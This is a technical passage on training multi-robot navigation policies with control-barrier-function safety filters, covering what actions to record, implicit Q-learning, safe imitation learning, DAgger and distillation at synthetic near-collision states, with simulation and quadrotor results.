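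The CBF-RL policies reached only 0 to 13% of their goals in the four-obstacle scene even with the filter still running, so removing the filter did not cause the low goal rates. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute them to the barrier reward, which penalises approaching any constraint, because every route through a crowded crossing approaches one. Their tests of soft actor-critic without any penalty support this explanation. In the hardest scene in the table, those policies collided in nearly every episode, but all the robots reached their goals. Adding the penalty cut collisions to 44% and goals to 11%, so the robots seem to have avoided many of the collisions by not crossing.

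With several robots, the penalty can also fall on the wrong one. In the two-robot version of the running example, the joint filter also corrects the robot that proposes to stand still. The baseline penalises both robots for the shortfall of each pair constraint, so the stationary robot receives a penalty for the other's proposal. It can reduce this penalty only by keeping its distance from every other robot.

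However, this baseline differs from the algorithm that Yang and colleagues published. Gadipudi and colleagues rebuilt it on a multi-agent version of soft actor-critic to match their other experiments, whereas the original uses PPO. They also rescaled the reward terms and summed the shortfalls over all constraints, while the original navigation task uses only the nearest obstacle or wall. In a crowded scene, the sum grows with the number of constraints that a proposal violates. Soft actor-critic also rewards a policy for keeping its actions random, and random proposals between several obstacles will often violate a constraint.

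The choice of weight is another weak point. They tried 0.3, 1 and 3 with one training run each in the four-obstacle scene, and kept 3 because it gave the fewest collisions. Since 3 was the largest value they tried, a heavier weight might have reduced collisions further. Choosing the weight by collisions alone also favours robots that stay put. The comparison is good evidence that a reward penalty carries over poorly from one robot to a crowd if the designer simply sums it over the constraints, but weaker evidence of how well CBF-RL could do if its own developers tuned it carefully.

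Gadipudi and colleagues still use a penalty in their policy loss. At each step, it is the squared amount by which a robot's own action violates its constraints. They split the constraint between each pair of robots in two, so that each robot is penalised only for its own share. They compute this penalty on a mixture of recorded states and artificial ones near obstacles, walls or other robots.

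## Imitating the corrected actions

The per-step gap penalty already, in effect, regresses the policy onto its own corrected actions. A designer can go further and use the filter as a teacher, training the policy on a record of what the robot did while the filter was running. The results depend heavily on what that record contains.

### What to store

Suppose the policy in the running example proposes (5, 0.3) and the robot executes (1, 0.3). The reward and the next state come from the executed move, but the training program can choose which action to record with them. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish four options:

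| Option | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | (5, 0.3) | task reward |
| Proposed action with penalty | (5, 0.3) | task reward minus a penalty |
| Corrected action | (1, 0.3) | task reward |
| Both | one entry for each action | penalty on the (5, 0.3) entry only |

On-policy algorithms, such as PPO, update the policy only from experience that the current policy just collected. Their update rules are derived on the assumption that the policy itself drew the recorded action, and recording the corrected action breaks this assumption. For example, if the policy draws its rightward speed from a bell curve centred on 5 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, a recorded speed of 1 m/s is 20 standard deviations from the centre, so the policy would practically never have drawn it.

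PPO limits how far one update may change the probability of a recorded action (by 10% or 30% in Krasowski and colleagues' experiments). The corrected action of 1 m/s is so far out in the tail of the policy's distribution that moving the centre by a single millimetre per second already changes its probability by about 10%. The update can also move the centre in the wrong direction. If driving at 1 m/s turned out worse than expected, the update makes that action less likely, which pushes the centre beyond 5 m/s. An on-policy algorithm therefore has to keep the proposed action and treat the filter as part of the environment, even though this causes action aliasing.

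Off-policy algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, can learn from actions that another controller chose, so they can treat the filter's corrected actions as expert demonstrations. The buffer's entry for (1, 0.3) is then accurate, because that action did lead to the recorded reward and next state. But if the buffer holds only corrected actions, it has no entry beyond 1 m/s for this state, and the critic's estimates there are guesses. The critic's slope beyond the limit could then be positive or negative, whereas it is zero when the buffer includes the proposed actions.

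Krasowski and colleagues compared the four options on two simulated stabilisation tasks, an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They trained five algorithms, two versions of PPO and three off-policy algorithms, ten times each. One filter replaced an unsafe proposal with a random safe action, and another projected it onto the nearest safe action, as in the running example. On the quadrotor, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with either filter, and a constant penalty was enough. Recording the corrected action helped with the projecting filter but hurt with random replacement, and the harm was clear with PPO. They suggest that random replacement changes the action more, so the recorded action is less likely to be one the policy would have drawn. They advise using the penalty where possible and recording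 the corrected action only with off-policy algorithms.

These experiments predate the methods for filter-free deployment and kept the filter on, so a high reward shows that the policy and filter work well together. The intervention rate better indicates how much of the filter's behaviour the policy has learned, but a policy that rarely needs correction can still crash without the filter. The averages also mix on-policy and off-policy algorithms, which makes the corrected action look worse than it would for off-policy algorithms alone.

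### A network fitted to past corrections

Only two of the 21 general-purpose methods in Krasowski and colleagues' survey learned from the corrected action alone. One was a shield for small grid worlds. The other came from Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), whose *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* also included an early version of the idea that a network can learn the filter's corrections.

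Cheng and colleagues filter each proposed action with a quadratic program whose barrier condition applies to the next time step. The program must predict the next state, and the designer's model of the machine may be poor, so they learn the model's error from data with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives an estimate and an uncertainty band. The barrier condition must hold across that band. If the program always has a solution, the system stays in the safe set with a probability that the designer sets by choosing the band's width.

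The basic filter compensates for the policy's mistakes but does not guide its exploration, so Cheng and colleagues extended the controller. As Krasowski and colleagues describe it, a neural network approximates the barrier correction, and the controller adds this estimate to the policy's proposed action before the quadratic program runs. If the policy proposes 5 m/s and the network supplies a shift of −3.9 m/s, the program receives 1.1 m/s and only has to remove another 0.1 m/s. Often the shifted action is already safe and needs no further correction.

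The filter therefore stayed in the controller. The learned shift left it less to correct, but the safety guarantee still came from checking the shifted action and correcting it where necessary. In tests on a pendulum and on a car following other cars, the method learned faster than the same reinforcement learning algorithms without barriers and stayed safe throughout training. These results support using the filter to guide exploration, but they don't show how the two networks would behave without it.

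### Learning only from executed actions

Even when an algorithm records the corrected action, it can still evaluate the critic at actions that the robot never executed. Soft actor-critic does this both when it updates the policy, by following the critic's gradient at the policy's own proposals, and when it trains the critic. The critic's training target adds the reward to the critic's estimate for the next state and the action that the policy would propose there.

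Gadipudi and colleagues avoid both steps with implicit Q-learning (IQL), a method that researchers developed for learning from a fixed set of recorded data. IQL evaluates the critic Q only at recorded actions, here the corrected ones. Alongside the critic it trains a value network V, which estimates the future reward from a state x without reference to a particular action. Leaving out the sums over robots, the two losses are:

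L_V = average of ℓ(Q(x, u_corr) − V(x))

L_Q = average of (Q(x, u_corr) − r − γV(x′))²

Here r is the reward, x′ is the next state, and γ is the discount factor, slightly below 1. The function ℓ(z) is a lopsided squared error, equal to τz² when z is positive and (1 − τ)z² when z is negative. Gadipudi and colleagues set τ to 0.7, so the loss is larger when V is too low than when it is too high by the same amount. Suppose the buffer holds two actions from the same state, equally often, with values of 10 and 0. Ordinary squared error (τ = 0.5) would put V at 5, while τ = 0.7 puts it at 7 and τ = 0.9 at 9. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action. IQL can thus estimate the value of a good policy without evaluating the critic on actions outside the buffer.

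The policy then learns by advantage-weighted regression:

L_policy = average of W ‖π(x) − u_corr‖², with W proportional to exp(βA) and A = Q(x, u_corr) − V(x)

π(x) is the policy's action and A is the advantage, which measures how much better the recorded action was than the value network's estimate for that state. With β = 3, the value that Gadipudi and colleagues use, an action whose advantage is higher by 0.5 counts about 4.5 times as much. They cap the exponential at 100 so that a few lucky entries can't dominate the average.

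The weight moves the policy towards the executed actions that worked out well, instead of having it imitate everything the robot did, including pointless wandering early in training. The target stays safe because it is a weighted average of safe actions. At half a metre from the obstacle, for example, every executed rightward speed is at most 1 m/s, so their weighted average is too. The same holds for any set of linear constraints, because the actions that satisfy them form a convex set. For the policy itself to stay safe, it must observe enough to tell apart states with different limits, and the network must fit the average accurately.

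Gadipudi and colleagues give extra weight to the steps at which the filter intervened. They multiply W by 1 + 5c, where c is the size of the correction as a fraction of the largest allowed action, capped at 1. In their velocity-controlled scenes, where the top speed is 2 m/s, a step corrected from 2 m/s to 1 m/s has c = 0.5, so it counts 3.5 times as much as an uncorrected step.

This weight also pushes the policy towards the safety limit, because a projecting filter returns actions on the boundary of the safe set. If the buffer holds an uncorrected 0.5 m/s and a corrected 1 m/s (the limit) with equal advantages, the weight raises the policy's target from 0.75 to 0.89 m/s. That is still within the limit, but it leaves less room for the network's errors. Krasowski and colleagues found in their experiments that a series of projected actions quickly left very few safe actions to choose from,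 since each one takes the system as close to danger as the filter permits.

IQL avoids overvaluing aliased proposals because its critic isn't trained on them. Whether the policy proposed 2 m/s or 5 m/s, the critic receives the entry for 1 m/s, which is correct with or without the filter. The policy is updated by regression onto recorded actions, so it doesn't follow the critic's slope beyond the limit. In the hardest training scene of Gadipudi and colleagues, IQL alone collided in 8% of unfiltered episodes, compared with 98% for soft actor-critic. They also train on synthetic near-collision states, which the buffer lacks.

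Conservative Q-learning, another method for recorded data, keeps the usual critic but pushes down its estimates at actions that the policy proposes and the data lack. Gadipudi and colleagues argue against it because it evaluates the critic at exactly those proposals whose values aliasing leaves undetermined, and because it is slow. The training target for a critic of executed actions depends on what the robot would execute in the next state, so each proposal sampled there must first go through the joint filter. With batches of 4,096 transitions and two updates per environment step, this requires 8,192 filter solves per step. At 0.4 ms each, they take about 3 s for every 0.05 s of simulated time. Any method that samples next actions from its policy and learns the values of executed actions faces the same delay.

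The argument about compute is the more persuasive of the two. A designer would want a lower estimate for (5, 0.3) before removing the filter, and Gadipudi and colleagues report no experiment that tests whether conservative Q-learning helps. The amount of compute also depends on the task, since evaluating the closed-form filter 8,192 times for a single robot takes little.

IQL can only choose among moves that the buffer contains, so Gadipudi and colleagues add good ones to it. They begin with 5,000 steps of noisy driving towards the goal, then replace the policy's proposal with a goal-directed one 30% of the time. The filter corrects these proposals like any others. The choice of τ also matters. The policies had no collisions in the three-robot training scene at any τ from 0.6 to 0.9, but when the same policies controlled 16 robots, the share of episodes with a collision rose from 4.3% at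 τ = 0.6 to 13.3% at τ = 0.9.

### Alternating imitation and safety steps

Advantage weights require a reward. A designer who has recordings of an expert instead can train the policy by imitation alone, but the expert may be unsafe, and the usual remedy of adding a safety penalty to the imitation loss brings back the problem of choosing its weight. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, keep the two aims apart and alternate between them. Each round of training has three parts:

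1. The program takes one gradient step on the imitation loss, which moves the policy towards the expert's actions.
2. It computes the policy's action at each training state and passes it through the filter to get a corrected action.
3. It takes K gradient steps that fit the policy to those corrected actions. K grows slowly from round to round, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds.

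One version keeps the corrected actions frozen during the K steps, and the other recomputes them before every step. Recomputing matters because a network uses the same weights for every state and can rarely match all its targets. Suppose the frozen target is 1 m/s in two states and the network can do no better than 1.1 in one and 0.9 in the other. Both errors count equally, so training stalls with one action still unsafe. If the targets are recomputed, the filter leaves 0.9 unchanged, and only the unsafe action still produces an error. Imitating demonstrations that the filter corrected in advance has the same weakness as frozen targets, because errors on the safe and unsafe sides count equally.

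Cao and Borrelli derive an error bound for the version with recomputed targets. Let d be the average distance (a root mean square) between the policy's actions at the training states and the nearest safe ones. Each safety step aims to close at least a share b of this distance. Because the states share weights, the step also moves the actions in ways it did not aim at, and κ_S is the largest size of this stray movement relative to the intended one. After K steps,

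d_K ≤ ρᴷ d_0, where ρ = 1 − b(1 − κ_S)

With b = 0.5 and κ_S = 0.2, ρ is 0.6, and eight steps leave less than 2% of the original distance. If K keeps growing, however slowly, d goes to zero, which a squared penalty never quite achieves when some of the expert's actions are unsafe. A second bound covers imitation quality. Write κ for the relative stray movement of the imitation step and d* for the distance from the expert's actions to the safe set. If κ + κ_S is below 1, the policy's actions end up within

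d* (κ + κ_S) / (1 − κ − κ_S)

of the best safe imitation of the expert. With κ and κ_S both at 0.1, that is a quarter of d*. With both at 0.45, it is nine times d*. Both bounds assume a fixed dataset and a convex set of safe actions in each state, and they cover the training states only.

The theory worked well on a problem that suits it, in which about 70% of the training states needed a correction. A network planned 20 steps of motion for a mass on a line. The mass had to approach a target close to the edge of its allowed range. Without a safety term, it left the range in 58% of episodes. A penalty in the loss reduced this to between 49% and 1%, depending on the penalty's weight. Alternating steps reduced it to 1% or less with each of three schedules for K, and used fewer gradient steps. In a variant where only 1.5% of the training states needed a correction, over 93% of the change that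 the safety steps made was on states that needed none, and extra steps no longer helped.

### The racing experiment

Cao and Borrelli then trained a policy to drive a simulated car around an L-shaped track. They collected the dataset during training with DAgger, a method in which the learner does part of the driving and the expert labels the states that come up, so the data include the learner's mistakes. The expert, an optimising controller that plans ahead, was fast but often left the allowed part of the track. The filter tried 57 candidates around each proposed action and kept the closest one that would still let a cautious backup controller stay on the track for the next 15 steps.

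After training, they removed the filter and ran each policy from 120 starting positions, for up to 12 laps per start. An episode counts as a violation if the car strays more than 0.55 m from the centreline or turns more than 90° from the direction of the track. Lap times include only laps completed before the first violation.

| Driver | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25.8% | 5.171 s |
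| Expert with the filter running | 0% | 5.219 s |
| Imitation of the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Imitation of the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Imitation plus penalty, at its best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Alternating steps, frozen targets | 6.1% | 5.142 s |
| Alternating steps, recomputed targets | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

Imitating a filter's recorded actions may not preserve its safety. In the fourth row, the policy trained to copy the filtered expert left the track in one episode out of 15, while the filtered expert never did. With recomputed targets, alternating steps came closest to the filtered expert's safety and kept the speed of plain imitation.

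The 1.0% comes from 7 violations in 720 episodes over six training runs, the first three of which had none. Cao and Borrelli added the other three after their initial comparison of safety weights, and these produced all seven violations, a rate of 1.9%. The later runs probably give the fairer estimate, since this safety weight had looked best partly because of the first three. The weight scales the safety steps, and the designer still has to make it large enough. At the three smallest values they tried, 12.7% of episodes had a violation, compared with 1.2% at the two largest. Setting it higher than necessary did no harm, whereas a large weight on the penalty made the car slower and less safe.

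The error bound cannot explain this result. The filter intervened at only 6 to 7.5% of the states that the safety steps used, and Cao and Borrelli put κ_S at about 0.94 or more. With b = 0.5, eight steps are then guaranteed to remove only about a fifth of the distance to the safe set, and the second bound would be about 16 times d* even if the imitation step were perfect.

Cao and Borrelli traced the gain to the data. They took the final buffer from runs with alternating steps (using a constant seven safety steps, which worked almost as well) and trained new policies on it by plain imitation, with no safety steps. These policies had violations in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 31% for new policies trained on the buffers from plain imitation. The safety steps apparently changed how the learner drove while the buffer was filling, so the expert labelled states where its own actions were safer.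 Cao and Borrelli did not repeat this test with the buffers from penalty training, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two methods comes from the data. They consider a run-time filter a sensible fallback for the finished policy.

### Corrections that the policy cannot predict

More data or better optimisation will not help if the corrected action depends on something that the policy does not observe. In the example with two robots half a metre apart, the joint filter lets them approach each other at no more than 1 m/s in total. If the first robot proposes to approach at v and the second at v′, and v + v′ exceeds 1 m/s, the filter gives the first robot a speed of

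v − ½(v + v′ − 1)

A policy that runs on the first robot has access to v but not v′. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that its average squared error is then at least a quarter of the variance of v′, given the robot's observations. If v is 2 m/s and v′ is equally likely to be 0 or 2 m/s, the correct speeds are 1.5 and 0.5 m/s. The variance of v′ is 1, so the error is at least 0.25. A policy reaches this minimum by always outputting the average, 1 m/s.

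That average is unsafe in the most important case, when both robots want to go at 2 m/s. Each imitates the filter as well as it can and approaches at 1 m/s, so the gap between them closes at 2 m/s, twice the limit. Further imitation would not correct this. Gadipudi and colleagues reduce the uncertainty by letting each velocity-controlled robot observe its neighbours' last actions, but these don't determine what the neighbours will do next.

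The robots can stay safe without copying the filter exactly, though. If each robot keeps to half of the allowed closing speed (0.5 m/s each here), the pair stays within the limit whatever their intended velocities. Gadipudi and colleagues prove that velocity-controlled robots that start in the safe set and all keep to such equal halves never collide with each other. This rule can make the robots slower, because the joint filter would let the first robot move at 1.5 m/s when the second's intended velocity is zero. The additional penalty in Gadipudi and colleagues' training uses a different split, which shifts with the filter's output and would allow the first robot 1.5 m/s in that case.

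If the filter is stricter than safety requires, a policy that learns only by imitating its outputs will be just as slow. Gadipudi and colleagues trained one version of their policy only to imitate a goal-seeking controller with the filter applied. In the scene with three robots, four obstacles and acceleration commands, its robots reached 93.2% of their goals, compared with about 95% for the filter itself. When they kept the reward-based regression and cut the weight on imitation to a fifth of its usual value, the robots reached 97.9%, still without a collision. But with 16 robots instead of three, the policies with the reduced weight had collisions in 36% of episodes, compared with 7% at the usual weight.

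## Choosing the states at which the policy is taught

A policy can match the filter closely in every recorded state and still collide, because its small errors lead the robot into states that were never recorded. In the running example, suppose the designer measures h from a line 7.5 cm in front of the obstacle, so that the robot can cross the line slightly without touching anything. The robot starts 50 cm from the line. The policy has learned the filter's speed limit of 2h but always drives 0.1 m/s above it. With the filter on, the robot is still 4.4 cm from the line after 23 control steps. Without the filter, it crosses the line at the 23rd step.

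Beyond the line, h is negative, and the barrier condition requires the robot to back away. If the policy's error stayed at 0.1 m/s there, the robot would stop 5 cm past the line, 2.5 cm short of the obstacle. But filtered training never produced a state with negative h, so the policy was never taught to retreat. The nearest recorded states mostly show a robot creeping forwards, and a network that continues this pattern at 0.1 m/s will hit the obstacle 0.75 s after crossing the line.

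The designer can take training states from the filtered buffer, from runs of the policy without the filter, or from a program that generates states and queries the filter at them without moving the robot.

### How small errors grow

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the standard analysis of this drift in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. They consider a learner that imitates an expert over an episode of T steps and makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the states that the expert visits. If mistakes did not affect later states, the learner would make Tε of them on average. But a mistake can lead to a state unlike any in the expert's data, and the learner may then go wrong at every remaining step. The bound on the expected number of mistakes therefore grows to T²ε. With 1,000 steps and ε = 0.0001, that is 100 mistakes instead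 of 0.1. This is a worst case, but mistakes do grow this way in some problems.

More data from the expert's own runs does not help. Ross and colleagues trained a controller to imitate a human player in a kart-racing game, on a track that floats in space. When they used only the player's laps, the kart kept falling off no matter how many laps they added, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The learner's character often got stuck against obstacles, where the expert had never been.

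Filtered reinforcement learning has a similar but narrower gap. The robot follows the policy's proposed actions wherever the filter does not change them, so the buffer contains the policy's detours and odd routes. The buffer lacks the states that the robot would have reached if the filter had not corrected the policy's actions.

### Letting the policy drive

DAgger, the algorithm Ross and colleagues propose, fills the gap by collecting training data while the learner drives. In the first round the expert drives, and the program fits a policy to the recorded actions. In each later round the latest policy drives, sometimes sharing control with the expert, and the expert labels every visited state with the action it would have taken. The program then refits the policy to all the labeled states collected so far. In the kart game, the policy no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of one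 lap each.

The bound for DAgger is roughly uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the states the learner visits. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action can cause a crash that no expert could prevent, u may be as large as T, and the bound is no better than before. When the expert is a safety filter, u is small for a robot that commands its velocity, since it can always stop. It may be as large as T for a robot that commands its acceleration, because braking one step too late can make a crash unavoidable.

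A filter is also a more convenient expert than a person. Zhang and Cho (2016) point out in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that a human driver tires quickly and labels poorly without feedback from the car. The joint filter for three robots, by contrast, takes 0.3 ms per query.

The drawback of DAgger is that the policy has to drive before it has learned to drive well. The racing game puts a fallen kart back on the track, but a physical robot would hit an obstacle. Leaving the filter on would prevent the collision but also keep the robot out of the states that DAgger needs to collect.

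One way to avoid this is to let the policy drive only in simulation. Cao and Borrelli did so for their racing car, reducing the expert's share of the driving by 1% per epoch (one round of training). They tested each policy alone every ten epochs. With every training method they compared, nearly every test episode before epoch 90 of 300 had a violation. Because the tests were simulated, those failures wasted only computing time. However, the states are only as realistic as the simulator, which matters most near contact and at the limits of grip.

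Another approach is for the expert to take control before any harm occurs. In SafeDAgger, Zhang and Cho add a second network that predicts, without consulting the expert, whether the policy's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. If so, the expert drives, and the program keeps only those states for labelling. In a car-racing simulator, SafeDAgger needed fewer expert labels than DAgger, and the resulting policy drove more laps without a crash. But the threshold measures disagreement about steering rather than danger, and does not account for braking. Early handover also leaves a gap in the training data, as the filter does, because the car never reaches the states that the expert prevented.

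The expert can also visit the dangerous states itself. *SAFE-GIL* (2024) uses reachability analysis, which computes how close each state is to unavoidable failure, to find the disturbance that pushes the system most towards danger. It applies such disturbances while the expert demonstrates, so the recordings include the expert's responses to critical situations. The policy never controls the system during data collection.

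Some methods add training states without extra driving. *Demonstration-Efficient Guided Policy Search via Imitation of Robust Tube MPC* (2021) imitates a planning controller that computes a "tube" around its planned path, a region that the system cannot leave as long as disturbances stay within known limits. A simple correction rule gives the right action anywhere in the tube, so the program can label extra states there with little computation. *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC* (2023) encloses the tube in a box and takes either the corners of the box or the centres of its faces as extra states. For a system with eight state variables, each recorded state yields 256 corners or 16 face centres.

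### Distillation at made-up states, step by step

Gadipudi and colleagues also make up their training states, but they place them near collisions. They call the method off-support safety-filter distillation, because the states lie outside the support of the recorded data, meaning the region that the data cover. At every update of the policy, the program does the following:

1. It draws 256 states, each of which describes the whole team. About 30% come straight from the replay buffer. Another 30% are buffer states with random noise added to the positions (standard deviation 0.3 m) and, for robots that command acceleration, to the velocities (0.5 m/s). The remaining 40% are synthetic. They keep the obstacles and goals of a recorded state but put robots within 0.6 m of an obstacle, a wall or each other, heading towards it. Acceleration-controlled robots get a random speed of up to 2 m/s, the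 top speed.
2. It computes what a simple hand-written controller, the reference controller, would do in each state.
3. It passes the reference actions of all the robots through the joint filter. The result y is the label.
4. It adjusts the policy to reduce the average of ‖π(o) − y‖² / u_max², where π(o) is the policy's action given what the robot observes and u_max is the largest allowed action. Robots that have reached their goals don't count.

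The reference controller for velocity commands heads for the goal at top speed but swerves around things in its way. Its direction is

w = g + Σ (1 − d)₊ (−g·n)₊ t

Here g is the unit vector towards the goal. The sum is over nearby objects. For each object, d is its distance in metres, n is the unit vector pointing away from it, and t is n rotated 90° clockwise. The subscript + replaces negative numbers with zero, so objects behind the robot or more than a metre away have no effect.

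In the running example, suppose the goal is directly behind the obstacle, so g = (1, 0). With d = 0.5 and n = (−1, 0), we get t = (0, 1) and w = (1, 0.5). At a top speed of 2 m/s, the reference action is (1.79, 0.89). The filter cuts the rightward speed to 1 m/s, so the label is (1, 0.89).

Without the sideways term, the label would be (1, 0), then (0.9, 0) one step later, and so on until the robot stopped safely in front of the obstacle and got stuck there. All the sideways terms turn the same way, so two robots that meet head-on each swerve to their own left and pass. For acceleration commands, the reference acceleration is three times the difference between the desired and current velocities, up to the limit of 6 m/s².

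This label differs from the target in the gap penalty, which is the policy's own proposal after correction. The gap penalty leaves a safe proposal such as (0.5, 0.3) unchanged, whereas distillation pulls it towards (1, 0.89), because the label is a complete recommendation for that state. Distillation gives the policy a sensible action in states where the buffer has no data, but it also trains the policy to copy a crude controller. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore combine distillation with the reward-based regression on executed actions.

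The squared error in step 4, like regression onto frozen targets, weights errors on the safe and unsafe sides equally. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore add their penalty on each robot's own violations at the same states, with ten times the weight. With u_max = 2 m/s and a label of 1 m/s, driving at 0.9 or 1.1 m/s adds 0.0025 to the distillation loss, and the penalty adds a further 0.025 at 1.1 m/s. Driving too fast therefore adds 11 times as much loss as driving too slowly by the same amount.

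The program updates the policy twice per step of the environment, so the labels require 512 filter solves per step. At 0.4 ms each, these take about 0.2 s, compared with the 3 s conservative Q-learning would need. The program treats each label as a constant, so it doesn't have to differentiate the filter. The robots never visit the made-up states, so learning from them causes no collisions. Gadipudi and colleagues recorded no collisions in any of their training runs.

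With four obstacles and three robots that observe the whole scene, the unfiltered policy collided in almost every test episode at first. Its collision rate fell below 20% within 50,000 training steps for velocity commands and 80,000 for acceleration commands, and stayed near 5% over the last 100,000 of the 300,000 steps.

### What each part contributes

Gadipudi and colleagues removed one component at a time in their hardest training scene, where three robots cross among four obstacles, controlling their acceleration and sensing only their surroundings. They then tested the same policies with 16 robots and two obstacles. Each figure comes from three training runs with 100 episodes each, all without a filter.

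| Training | 3 robots: episodes with a collision | 3 robots: goals reached | 16 robots: episodes with a collision | 16 robots: goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning and distillation (full method) | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
| Distillation only | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| Implicit Q-learning only | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Soft actor-critic and distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% | 99.6% |
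| Soft actor-critic only | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

The choice of states matters far more than the choice of learning algorithm. Implicit Q-learning avoids the overvalued proposals that make soft actor-critic fail in the training scene, but with 16 robots, policies trained with either algorithm collide in every episode. Sixteen robots make 120 pairs instead of the three in the training scene, so there are many more chances to collide in each episode, and the filtered data contain no crowded near-collisions. Adding distillation lowers the collision rate to 13% or less with either algorithm.

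The table is weaker evidence that implicit Q-learning works better with distillation. The gap between 7% and 13% is too large to be explained by sampling error over 300 episodes. But Gadipudi and colleagues also trained the full method with other sensing radii, and those policies collided in 12 to 16% of the 16-robot episodes. The default radius of 3 m gave the lowest rate, with no clear trend at smaller or larger radii, so the 7% may partly reflect lucky training runs.

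With 16 robots, the policy trained by distillation alone collides least because it learns only from filtered actions, many of them in states near a collision. It has no reward signal, so nothing teaches it to prefer reaching its goal over waiting, and 7.4% of its robots, just over one per episode, did not reach their goals. The reward-based regression teaches the policy to make progress, but only in the buffer's states, which never have more than three robots. The regression also gives extra weight to corrected actions, which lie at the safety limit. A policy that has learned to pass close to its neighbours has less margin for the larger errors it makes in an unfamiliar crowd.

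The strength of the effect varies with the weight of the reward-based regression. The first row of this table shows distillation alone, and the default weight is 10.

| Weight on the reward-based regression | 3 robots: goals reached | 16 robots: episodes with a collision | 16 robots: goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2% | 2.0% | 92.6% |
| 3 | 93.8% | 1.7% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 93.4% | 7.0% | 99.6% |
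| 30 | 96.4% | 36.0% | 99.6% |

With a weight of 3, the robots in the crowd reach almost all the missing goals and collide no more than with distillation alone. Higher weights bring the 16 robots no further gain and cause more collisions. Doubling the weight on distillation has a similar effect to reducing the weight on reward, with collisions in 1.3% of episodes and 99.6% of goals reached.

None of this is visible in the training scene, where no setting produced a collision and goal rates were highest with the heaviest reward weight. A designer who tuned the weight there would choose 30, the worst value for a larger team. To choose well, the designer has to test in harder scenes, which can then no longer serve as an independent test of the finished policy.

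### Larger teams and real quadrotors

A policy trained on three robots can run on twenty because each robot's network processes its neighbours as a list of any length. For every robot or obstacle within sensing range, the list gives the direction, the barrier value h, the size and the relative velocity. An attention layer then takes a weighted average over the list to produce a summary of fixed size.

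Gadipudi and colleagues ran their three-robot policies on teams of up to twenty, with two obstacles. In the circle layout, all the robots start on a circle and cross through the middle to the opposite side. In the random layout, starts and goals are random. Neither layout had collisions with up to eight robots. In the random layout, the share of episodes with a collision stayed below 1% up to 16 robots and reached 3.3% at twenty, and over 99% of the robots reached their goals. The circle layout was harder. Collisions began beyond twelve robots, and the rate was 7% at 16. Most were with obstacles, which have the smaller safety margin.

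The policies also controlled Crazyflie quadrotors flying in a horizontal plane, with no filter at any point. Each drone used the policy for acceleration commands, which had never trained on real flight data. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without touching anything. Of these 17 flights, eight used three drones that received the whole scene, seven used three drones with limited sensing range, and two used five drones with limited sensing range. The drones exchanged no information. In these 17 flights, their centres came no closer than 18 cm, and propellers touch at 13 cm.

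The one contact came when two drones met in a narrow opening in a row of obstacles. The policy's commands steered them together, not poor tracking of those commands. This was the policy's only flight through this tight layout, the hardest hardware test it faced. Even if all 18 flights had been equally difficult, one failure in 18 would be compatible with a true failure rate between about 0.1% and 27%.

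The flights were also less demanding than the simulations. Gadipudi and colleagues shrank the arena to 37.5% of its simulated size and slowed time by a factor of two, which reduced the top speed along each axis from 2 m/s to about 0.38 m/s. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, and a laptop computed all the actions. The obstacles were stacks of buckets with a radius of 16 cm, represented in the policy's input as discs of 30 cm. In four flights a drone's own disc overlapped one of these larger discs, which the simulator would have counted as a collision, but the extra space kept the propellers at least 3 cm from the buckets.

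### What made-up states require

Synthetic sampling requires the designer to know which states are dangerous. For discs on a flat floor, the program only has to place a robot near something it could hit and point it in that direction. It is much harder to specify which poses of a humanoid on stairs lead to a fall, and the robot would never take most randomly sampled poses. *An Improved Data Augmentation Scheme for Model Predictive Control Policy Approximation* (2023) discusses sampling strategies based on the similar observation that a running system is unlikely to visit all its feasible states equally often.

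Sampling states without targeting dangerous ones can waste most of the effort. In their racing experiment, where the filter rarely had anything to correct, Cao and Borrelli took half of the states for the safety steps from the training batch and half from a fixed bank of states.

The program must also know what the policy would observe in a state that never occurred. This takes simple arithmetic if the policy observes distances and velocities, but a camera image has to be rendered. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) distil into another filter instead of a policy, training a network to correct a wheeled robot's actions from camera images. They record simulated drives with and without the teacher filter to cover the states that each produces. At every recorded state, they vary the proposed action and query the teacher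 filter for each variant. The image stays the same, so the extra examples need no further simulation. This covers many actions at each state, but no states beyond those of the drives.

The filter must also be able to compute a correction in any state. A barrier filter with an exact formula can do this if every robot's position is known. A learned filter is less reliable because it has to extrapolate far from its training data, and distillation would pass any errors on to the policy. Zhang and colleagues use a neural network as their filter, so they keep old unsafe and near-boundary transitions in the replay buffer. Otherwise, as the task policy improves and the states it visits change, the filter could forget how to handle the dangerous ones.

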